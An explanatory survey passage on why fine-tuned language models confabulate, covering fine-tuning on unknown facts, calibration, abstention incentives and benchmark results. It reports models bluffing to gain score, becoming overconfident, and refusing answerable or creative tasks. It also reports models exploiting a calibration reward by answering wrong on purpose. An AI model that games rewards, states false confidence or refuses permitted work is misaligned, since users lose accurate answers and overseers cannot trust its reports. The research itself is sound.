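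The most direct evidence that tuning can make confabulation worse comes from the HighlyKnown questions, which the base model always answered correctly under greedy decoding with suitable prompts. After 50 passes over Unknown examples alone, the tuned model answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly.

Stopping early or removing the Unknown examples avoided most of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At the early stop, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The share it got right was the same after 50 passes. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar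 questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are "I don't know", the model is more likely to respond that way too.

### Light and full fine-tuning

How much a model learns from its training answers also depends on the training method. LoRA, a popular lightweight method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

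They repeated Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison. LoRA mainly changed how sentences began and style words such as "However" and "typically", while most of the content still came from the base model. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the answer. GPT-4 rated LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000.

Four experts then looked for the source of false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers. They traced 87% of the phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. One fully tuned model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, took parts of its answer from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. These percentages are rough because the experts had to judge whether a phrase came from a given example, but the gap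 is large.

The style of the training answers alone can also lead to confabulation. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long, detailed answers, Llama 2 7B sometimes began with correct facts and then invented more to reach the usual length. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the tuned model's answers had less depth but scored higher for factuality.

### Interference between similar names

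In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treated hallucination caused by fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small base model, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. They held other HighlyKnown facts out of training to test what the model forgot. In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out questions fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts, so learning the new facts caused the decline.

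There were three possible explanations: training might teach a general habit of answering without knowledge, the model might run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between them, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

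Fine-tuning on a million invented places lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points when their labels looked like names and by no more than 4 when the labels were random. The model learned both sets completely, so neither the number of new facts nor their being unknown can explain the difference. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for name-like labels, 7.2 for names with one scrambled piece, 3.8 for names with two, and 2.1 for random labels.

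Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. It stores each fact as a link between a key, which is the internal representation of a name, and an answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old name by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output direction for answer $y$, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the direction for the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. Enough pushes of this kind can lift a wrong answer above "Italy". The formula explains which facts are most at risk, though it is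 too simplified to predict exact rates of forgetting.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, proposed a different mechanism. They invented people with birth years, death years, university subjects and universities, and taught a base model some of these facts in further pretraining, so they knew exactly which ones it had been trained on. They then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as universities, were unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model gave less attention to the person's name and more to the surrounding words of the question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention to the name and reduced the errors.

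The two mechanisms could operate together. But Kaplan and colleagues worded their questions the same way for name-like places and random labels, so a general loss of attention to names would not by itself explain why the damage differed so much.

Their results are weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. They measured damage to facts the model had known, but a habit of guessing would show most clearly on questions the model could never answer. A model might also treat random labels as a special case, so that guessing learned on them doesn't carry over to real names.

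### Two ways to protect what the model knows

Kaplan and colleagues offer one remedy for when the model only has to learn a task and another for when it should also learn new facts.

Selective freezing is for the first case. Most language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and play a large part in storing facts. The developer freezes the feed-forward weights and trains only the attention weights on the usual examples. The model can then learn the answer format but has little means of storing new facts.

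Self-distillation is for the second case, and works as follows:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format without having to learn new facts.
2. Save a fixed copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities move away from the teacher's.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imit}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}},\, \pi_\theta\big)\right]$$

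The first term is the usual imitation loss. In the second, $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the same training text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty, much as $\beta$ does in preference training. The imitation loss can still raise the probability of a new answer, while the penalty discourages needless changes among the alternatives. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

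| Training of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

LoRA gave only modest protection once the model had trained long enough to learn the new facts. Ghosh and colleagues trained for just three passes, so LoRA may have done better in their study partly because it learned less of the new material.

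Ordinary training data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. They tested the model on 229 HighlyKnown facts related to Alpaca's content. They also gave it 200 instructions and had a larger model compare its answers with reference answers.

| Training on Alpaca | Facts correct at the end | Change from peak | Change from start | Answers preferred |
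|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Standard | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points | 47.2% |

Standard training peaked at 86.9% after three passes, the highest score in any of the runs, so much of its 7.4-point decline reversed an earlier gain. It finished only about six questions out of 229 below the base model, which could be chance. The final gap between standard training and the two remedies was larger, and it agrees with the controlled experiments. Scores for answer quality varied by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation did about as well as standard training, and attention-only training probably did a little worse.

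### Fitting the answers to the model's knowledge

Another approach keeps the training method but changes the training answers to contain only what the base model knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this "knowledge-aligned" tuning on the base models Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The training data were about 3,500 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations.

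An earlier method, FLAME, replaces answers that require knowledge with ones the base model writes. These answers may contain confabulations, so a new variant, Evidence Rewrite, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. UNIT-cut, another earlier method, removes claims from the human answers if the model gives them a low probability.

Recall Rewrite, the researchers' main proposal, also starts from the human answers, but it tests the base model's knowledge by asking it questions. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the training answer, or replaces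 the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

One human answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen did not know this and gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten of its answers, so the rewritten answer left out the 85% figure. The process also made mistakes, such as replacing the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal even though it had marked no claim as unknown.

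Becker and colleagues asked the tuned models about 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark and had them write biographies of 500 people. Automatic fact-checkers compared each claim with web pages or Wikipedia. The percentages below are the share of claims the checkers found supported, excluding refusals and claims they could not decide.

| Model and training | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: refusals |
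|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, standard | 76.6% | 2 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, FLAME | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 0 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 1 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 55 | 56.2% | 252 |
| Qwen 3 4B, official assistant | 85.9% | 85 | 60.5% | 243 |
| OLMo 3 7B, standard | 77.9% | 6 | 37.3% | 3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 40 | 47.3% | 120 |
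| OLMo 3 7B, official assistant | 78.5% | 29 | 51.8% | 229 |

Much of Recall Rewrite's improvement comes from abstention, and most of the refusals were sensible. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people, and the standard Qwen model gave mostly false biographies of at least 224 of them. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer, while the Recall Rewrite model declined to answer. The Recall Rewrite model could also be too cautious. It refused to describe the drug Lovenox, about which the standard model made 21 claims, all supported.

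When both models wrote a biography, Recall Rewrite reduced the average number of false claims from 15.6 to 8.0 and the number of true ones from 14.7 to 10.3. In a few cases it recovered knowledge that standard tuning had suppressed. For example, the standard model described Monocle3 as a device for stimulating the brain, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly called it a tool for analyzing gene activity in single cells.

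Another experiment with Qwen comes closer to testing whether training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training answers but always included the same 302 refusals. When all the claims were known, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It declined 13 when half the claims were unknown and 4 when all of them were. A few hundred refusals had little effect when the other answers required knowledge the model lacked. Training answers with more unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

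Becker and colleagues also tested Qwen on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on false premises and others ask about things that don't exist. Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 57% to 64% on the first set, from 44% to 66% on the second and from 51% to 79% on the third. The model also declined more answerable questions. F1, which accounts for both kinds of mistake, rose from 67.4 to 68.7, from 56.4 to 68.8 and from 58.0 to 69.9. Whether a model should risk an answer also depends on how users or benchmarks score wrong answers and abstentions.

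General ability changed little. Qwen's average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 69.8 after standard tuning and 68.9 after Recall Rewrite. Instruction following dropped because the model unnecessarily refused 30 tasks, mostly creative writing.

In the developers' own checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after imitation training to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after outcome training, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On WildHalu the share barely changed, from 77.9% to 76.6% and then 78.5%. Later training therefore reduced the number of false biographies, largely by making the model decline more often. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the later stages would add to the benefit of Recall Rewrite.

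### What small models leave uncertain

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Ghosh and colleagues included Llama 2 70B in some of theirs, and Dang and colleagues extended their key experiments to a 32-billion-parameter model. A larger model knows more, so fewer training answers should contain facts it lacks. It may also have more capacity to keep similar names distinct. After standard training on unknown facts, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Kaplan and colleagues tested still answered 85% to 86% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 78% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. That suggests the damage shrinks with size, but three models from two families are too few to establish whether it becomes negligible.

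Some remedies may transfer to larger models better than others. Self-distillation worked in both of these models, which still got about 95% of held-out facts right. Training all the attention weights no longer gave enough protection, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one group of them. Recall Rewrite cost only \$44 for about 3,500 short examples, but it requires many questions for every claim and has not been tried on the much larger and more varied data behind current assistants. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 tried to match its tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining, so the general idea has already been used on a large scale.

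## Confidence and willingness to say "I don't know" after fine-tuning

Users will ask a model questions it cannot answer, no matter how well developers match the training answers to its knowledge. Whether it confabulates depends on its confidence, which should be lower for answers that are likely to be wrong, and on its willingness to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Post-training affects both, sometimes in opposite directions.

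### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a model's answers. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

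$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of answers in a bin that were right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 55% confidence, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 points.

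A model can have a low ECE and still be unable to spot its own mistakes. If it gives every answer with 50% confidence and half of them are right, its ECE is zero, but a user can't tell from the confidence which half to trust. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

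We can expect some kinds of post-training to damage calibration. If 60% of documents continue a sentence with A and 40% with B, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But if post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, and A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a model that answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise gets an average reward of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty even when the evidence is divided.

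### Six models before and after tuning

Tuned models usually answer in a chat format, so poor calibration could come from the format instead of the training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these two effects. They tested six base models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters. They first gave each base model and its tuned version the same plain-text prompt, so that only the training differed, and then gave the tuned version the questions again in its chat format.

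| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
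| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, tuning raised the calibration error by 13.1 points and the chat format added another 2.7. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 0.066 to 0.118 with tuning and to 0.167 with the chat format, so the format added almost as much error as the tuning. In the Qwen and Gemma models, tuning caused most of the increase. The unfamiliar plain-text prompt is unlikely to explain the tuned models' poor calibration, because every tuned model was more accurate than its base model on that prompt.

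In each family, tuning raised the larger model's calibration error by less than half as much as the smaller model's. Gemma 3 4B was the extreme case. In the chat format it was right 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 42 points, roughly what one would expect if it put nearly all its probability on a single answer letter on each question.

The tuned models had been through all of post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the damage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations, both involving preference training. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and training towards the preferred answer can lower the probability of alternatives that might be correct.

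Ordinary users never see the probabilities of answer letters, so the researchers also asked the models directly how confident they were. They used three measures: the probability a model gave to the word "true" when asked if an answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". In all 18 combinations of model and method, the base model had a lower calibration error than its tuned version, with or without the chat format. Percentages were often far off even before tuning. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's error was 0.35 for the base model and 0.51 for the tuned model in its chat format. The researchers asked about each of the four answer options in turn, and three were wrong, so a model that expressed high confidence in every option did badly.

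### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format also marks who wrote what. To test whether this matters, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then asked for the model's confidence in it. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the calibration error were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

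| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points | +7.7 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points | +8.7 points |
| Verbal label | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points | +11.3 points |

Only one option per question is right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

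The result is surprising because tuned models are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user, and this would have produced the opposite pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, assuming it would otherwise have answered differently. That assumption was often false in this test, because the researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including ones it would not have chosen.

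Their remedy, which requires no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's in a new prompt and ask for the model's confidence in it. The calibration error fell by 10 to 26 points on average on MMLU, by 8 to 14 points on GSM8K and by 6 to 8 points on TruthfulQA.

The MMLU figures may overstate the remedy's benefit. Because there are three wrong options for every right one, anything that lowers confidence overall will reduce the error. The models' confidence in right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily, so the remedy may reduce general overconfidence without doing much to help users find the mistakes.

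Some of the excess confidence may come from how models learn to express confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the public training data of several OLMo and Llama models for the sources of this stated confidence. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score and the model's reply. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the stated confidence by checking how closely a training step on each text would match one on the model's own statement.

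In OLMo 2 7B, texts about the subject had more influence than texts about confidence 1.42 times as often as the reverse. In OLMo 2 13B the ratio was 0.78, so texts that merely contained words such as "confidence" often outweighed texts about the subject. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Post-training raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others. Because two sizes of the same model gave opposite results and such estimates of influence are noisy, learning confident language this way is a plausible but unestablished cause of bad calibration.

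### Making abstention worthwhile

Good calibration prevents confabulation only if the model abstains when its confidence is low, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on exams. Students also learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while developers judge models mostly by exam-style tests.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

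$$q - (1-q)L$$

which is above zero only when $q > L/(1+L)$. To make abstention the better choice below a confidence threshold $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A confidence threshold $t$ of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. Giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

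Exam boards have long used such penalties. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also propose that each question state its own scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold depends on the situation, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. A model given the rule can limit its guesses to questions where guessing is harmless.

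They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using a basic safeguard against confabulation: the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Each table cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
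|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard, but the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

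When the stated penalty was zero, the safeguard slightly raised accuracy for all four models. This comparison is less direct because Kalai and colleagues used a different version of the safeguard, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. They also acknowledge that real users seldom specify a threshold, so a model still has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

A model can get better at abstaining without becoming better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question incorrectly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. So the increase in ECE after tuning doesn't show that tuned models confabulate more. In the MMLU test, the models had to choose one of four letters and could not abstain.

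### Can a model tell when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to the guessing argument, rejects the idea that better grading could solve the problem. It argues that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for a claim, and that it can learn to produce the words "I don't know" in certain contexts but can't determine when they are appropriate.

Results from two OpenAI models are evidence against the strong form of this claim. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, both with the ordinary questions and with an added instruction to guess if unsure, and recorded the following results.

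| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its right answers increased by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right. If it had been abstaining at random, the extra answers would have been about as accurate as the others. GPT-5-mini mostly said "I don't know" to questions it would have got wrong.

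Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate, and Laubrock's probes could read the truth of simple statements even when the model's answer was wrong. Such a signal is a starting point for abstention, but it doesn't explain how a tuned model turns the signal into a refusal. The closest finding, from Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, is that some attention components in Llama 3 8B Instruct contribute both to false answers and to the refusal of harmful requests. This is only indirect evidence, because refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance.

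*Incentives or Ontology?* is right that the ability is imperfect, since scores are negative under heavy penalties, but an imperfect signal is enough for incentives to matter.

### Is grading the cause?

The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a more reliable system look worse, but nobody retrained a model under a different scoring rule, so it doesn't show that those scores caused the models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that the theory includes both missing knowledge and rewards for answering as causes but does not separate them by experiment. One way to separate them is to compare questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs.

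*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise treats the claim that rewards favor answering over abstaining as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and then measure false answers, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. All three measures are needed because a reward that only made the model silent would also reduce false answers.

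Others think there is already strong evidence that at least outcome training makes models less willing to say "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning discourages abstaining throughout training if it never rewards it. The paper cites a benchmark of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects on which the models had been specifically trained. It also cites an experiment in which training on GSM8K's mathematics problems increased "tool hallucination", which includes calling tools the model doesn't have.

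The 24% figure averages only two pairs of models, and outcome training does not always reduce abstention. In the official checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, refusals to write a biography rose slightly during this training. The effect probably depends on what else the developer rewards and on whether the training problems include any that the model should decline.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It launched with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

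Let $C$ be the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, $W$ the percentage it answers wrongly, and $U$ the rest, which are partial answers and abstentions. The benchmark reports three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = C, \qquad \text{net score} = C - W, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+U}$$

Accuracy counts wrong answers and abstentions the same. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

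Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67) and failed to answer 21% correctly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (12/21). Because these figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%.

The measures rank the models differently because they reward different things. Claude Fable 5.2, run at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, and by the same arithmetic its accuracy is at most about 66%. It gives fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.2, but it also answers at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for that model.

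A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is bluffing, either. Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 91% of the questions and got about 87% of those answers right. A perfectly calibrated model could be 87% confident in each of 91 answers and decline the other nine questions. It would be following the scoring rule correctly, since 87% is well above the 50% threshold, but its hallucination rate would still be 57%. If each wrong answer instead lost 9 points, the same responses would score about −29, worse than abstaining every time. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how serious an error is.

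A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

The ranking has changed since the launch in November 2025. At that time, according to Artificial Analysis, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was a little over a quarter, less than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google's models have gone from a rate of around 80% or more to 4% in about a year. The question set has changed, but mostly by losing questions that models were getting right, which don't count towards the hallucination rate. Greater knowledge alone can't explain the fall, because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The newer models must be much more willing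 to abstain or give a partial answer on those questions.

### Training models to abstain

Controlled experiments show that training can greatly change a model's willingness to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both did this with imitation training, but their models then gave fewer correct answers.

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention or honest confidence directly, but the reward needs careful design. Suppose a model earns $a$ points for a right answer and loses $(c - y)^2$ points for poor calibration, where $c$ is its stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If its best answer has probability $q$ of being right and it honestly states $c = q$, its expected reward is

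$$aq - q(1-q)$$

The model could also deliberately give a wrong answer and state a confidence of 0, which guarantees a reward of 0. This is better than answering honestly whenever $a < 1 - q$. With $a = 0.5$, the average reward for answering honestly is −0.06 on a hard question where $q = 0.3$, and 0.24 on an easy question where $q = 0.8$, so the model does better by failing deliberately only on the hard question. Setting $a$ to 1 or more removes the incentive to fail.

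*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this kind of damage in practice. Models trained with badly designed rewards exploited the confidence term and were less accurate, mainly on harder questions, than models trained for accuracy alone. Among the rewards that prevented this exploitation, some left models relatively overconfident and others left them relatively underconfident.

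A fixed reward for abstaining could teach a model to give up on questions it can answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied models that answer from retrieved documents and found that when a model sometimes replied "I don't know" to a question, its other attempts at the same question could be right. It also found a calibration error of 0.318, with many wrong answers given at over 80% confidence. *CalibraRL* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how well the model does on each question, and penalizes gaps between confidence and correctness.

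Training for abstention could produce gaps as large as those on AA-Omniscience, but the benchmark cannot show that it did, because Artificial Analysis compares finished products that also differ in size, training data and every stage of post-training. Testing the explanation would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in the reward for abstaining. The comparison would need to measure accuracy as well as the hallucination rate, because a model can lower that rate by withholding answers it knows.

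## Irrelevant text and stray instructions in the prompt

Unrelated text in a prompt can make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, and language models solved notably fewer of them. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits this test, GSM-IC, with first revealing the weakness.

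*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of five base models to find out how altering a problem makes them less likely to solve it. Mistral 7B solved 66% of the original problems and 38% of the altered ones when it wrote out its working, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 64% and 47%.

### How an unrelated sentence affects the answer

Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which a base model should continue with "Berlin". They put different sentences in front of it and measured the change in the logit for "Berlin", the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

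| Text before the question | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third, relative to any word whose logit stays the same. The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as a flat contradiction did. Averaged over many facts, a short unrelated text lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five.

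Each attention layer contains many separate units called heads, which carry information from some positions in the text to others. With "Computers are useful" in front of the question, the following happens:

1. Feed-forward layers add related information at each word's position. They do this for "Germany", but also for "Computers". The information at "Germany" is much the same with or without the extra sentence, so the model has not lost the fact.
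2. Some heads copy earlier words to the last position in the prompt, where the model computes the next token. They copy "Computers" along with everything else.
3. Heads in the middle layers look for a possible answer in the prompt. They mostly skip the unrelated text, giving it about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer that the prompt states outright.
4. Other heads, mostly in the later layers, shift some of their attention to the unrelated sentence and add less support for "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads.

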